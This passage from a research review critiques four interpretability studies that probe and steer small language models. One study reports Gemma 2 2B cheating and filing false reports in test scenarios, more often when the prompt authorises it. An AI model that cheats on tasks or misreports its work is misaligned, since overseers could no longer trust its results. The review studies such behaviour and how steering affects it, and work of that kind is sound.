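With 72% observed agreement and about 50% expected by chance, κ = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two passes by Sonnet with different example judgements agreed less (κ = 0.35). The estimated rate of cheating without steering therefore varies widely. In the variable scenario, it is 26% in the main experiment, and in the suppression experiment it is 80% with Sonnet as judge and 33% with Opus.

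Sonnet and Opus disagreed even more on other labels. Sonnet labelled the model as fixated on its goal in 93% of responses without suppression and in none with it, while Opus applied that label to every response in both conditions. The author therefore treats the exact rates as uncertain, disregards differences under about 15 points, and notes that only Sonnet judged most of the authorisation results. All the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of scenario.

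None of these experiments tests whether a prompt works through the authorisation direction, although the data would make that easy to try. In the false-report scenario, the model cheated in 65% of runs when the prompt authorised the action and 42% when it didn't. A necessity test would show how much of that 23-point gap depends on the direction. The cached-answer scenario is less suitable for this test because there is little gap to explain, with rates of 21% and 19%.

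### Framing in mental-health conversations

In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote each of 653 descriptions of mild, ambiguous distress in six ways and gave them to seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They labelled each response as either supportive but restrained, or reading more into the user's state than the user had said.

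Writing the concern as clinical documentation had the largest effect, raising the odds of an interpretive response about sixfold (e^1.81 = 6.1) compared with the plain version. In Gemma 9B, the rate rose from 35% to 96%. Elsewhere the paper gives 63% for the same case, which is close to the 61-point increase and may be a mislabelled difference. The paper also states once that documentation lowered the rate, which contradicts its regression.

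The six versions were meant to express the same concern, but their examples differ in more than framing, so the models may have been answering different requests. The plain version is about feeling "emotionally unsettled" and not knowing what to make of it. The documentation version is a note that begins "Patient reports", so the model is no longer talking to the person in distress. Another version says the user is trying to understand why they feel this way, which invites an interpretation, and another adds a worry about relationships and daily functioning. By contrast, putting "In a mental health support setting" before the original sentence had no significant effect.

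Bedoui and colleagues tested readout by training probes on five of the framings and evaluating them on the sixth. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of response, was 73% to 83%. A classifier that only counted words in the prompts reached 89% to 94%. They argue that the probes must detect something beyond wording because the probes generalise to a new framing. But they don't report the same held-out test for the word-count classifier, so the comparison can't show that the probes detect more than wording.

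The probes also used activations from the last token of the response, so they detected what kind of response the model had just written, which those activations would almost certainly represent. Using activations from the end of the prompt would come closer to testing the effect of the framing.

To steer the models, the researchers computed the average difference between restrained and interpretive responses, then subtracted the interpretive direction at the last generated token. They tried four strengths on 50 prompts per model, about eight per framing.

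| Models | Reported effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5B | The clearest reductions in interpretive responses |
| The other five | Mixed: smaller reductions in some, little response in others |
| Several models at higher strengths | The rate partly rose again |

They show the sizes of these effects only in a chart, without intervals. With 50 prompts, a drop from 60% to 40% would have an interval of about 19 points either way if the two sets of responses were independent, so a much smaller drop would be hard to distinguish from noise. Weak or disengaged responses didn't become much more common, which is evidence against general damage. But they didn't try a random vector or steer in the opposite direction, and the rebound at higher strengths is a reason to run both controls. They also didn't test whether steering narrowed the gap between framings, which would stay the same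 if steering lowered the rate equally for every version of a prompt.

### The four studies side by side

| Study | What the prompt changed | What could be read out | What the intervention changed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Barkett, Gemma 3 4B | Wagers and risk ratings across 25 models, not in the human pattern; no separate result for Gemma | Whether a loss was settled, in 91.1% of held-out pairs and 80.6% of wager pairs | Median answers didn't move; average wagers rose slightly under both signs | Readout without demonstrated control; the weak positive control leaves the reason open |
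| *Under Pressure*, Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 2B | Shortcut words in 11 of 20 runs under pressure and none under calm, with permission mixed in | Differences between messages after the answer, almost all at the final layer | Choices on four questions, in opposite directions in the two models | A prompt effect, probably due to permission; no good evidence of control |
| *Emotion steering moves cheat*, Gemma 2 2B | Authorisation changed cheating in one scenario (65% against 42%) and not in another (21% against 19%) | Cheating within known conditions, but not in new ones | Story vectors changed cheating, sometimes under both signs; subtracting probe directions had no consistent effect | Some evidence of control by the authorisation vector; no test of whether prompts work through it |
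| Bedoui and colleagues, seven models | Much more interpretation for clinical notes, which also changed the request | The kind of response just written, in framings new to the probe | Fewer interpretive responses in some models, on 50 prompts each | A large prompt effect and preliminary evidence of control; no test of whether framing works through the direction |

### A proposed test of the null result in Gemma 3 4B

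Walsh and Barkett's two explanations are the easiest to separate. They plan to steer at layers 14 to 22, at all token positions and at several layers together. They might find an effect, but if they didn't, both explanations would still be possible. The experiment proposed here, which is not part of their study, adds a better control and an edit of natural size.

The experiment would first measure the prompt effect in Gemma alone by sampling each of the 324 pairs of wager prompts several times. If Gemma gives the same wagers for open and settled losses, there is no prompt effect for the direction to mediate, and the experiment should move to a model or task where the prompt changes behavior.

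The next step is to find a control question that Gemma can answer. One candidate is "Could a win in this same bet still cancel the loss?" The researcher would test several wordings without steering, swapping the order of the answers on half the prompts, and keep one that Gemma answers correctly at least 90% of the time. Answers that accurate have to depend on whether the loss is settled, so an edit that changes this information should change the answers.

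The researcher would swap the two projections within each pair, as Tigges and colleagues did with film reviews. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, sets the size of its edits similarly, shifting an activation until the probe gives the reading that a changed input should have produced. The researcher would make the swap at every token from the description of the outcome onwards, at layers 14 to 22, using a separate direction for each layer. If the wordings differ in length, the researcher can use the average over the outcome sentence in place of a matching token. For comparison, the researcher would make shifts of the same size along random directions.

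The same edit would then run on both tasks.

| Does the control answer change? | Does the wager change? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit works, and Gemma doesn't use this direction to choose wagers |
| Yes | Yes | Gemma does use it, and the original edit was too narrow or the wrong size |
| No | No | The edit still doesn't work, so the result says nothing about wagers |
| No | Yes | The direction probably affects wagers through something other than whether the loss is settled |

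The result in the first row would support Walsh and Barkett's explanation if the estimate is precise enough. If the change in wager varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 150 francs, 324 pairs would give a 95% interval of about 16 francs either way. The precision needed depends on the size of the prompt effect from the first step. If that effect is 60 francs, this interval would be narrow enough to rule out a direction that accounts for most of it. It would be too wide to rule out a direction that accounts for part of a 15-franc effect.
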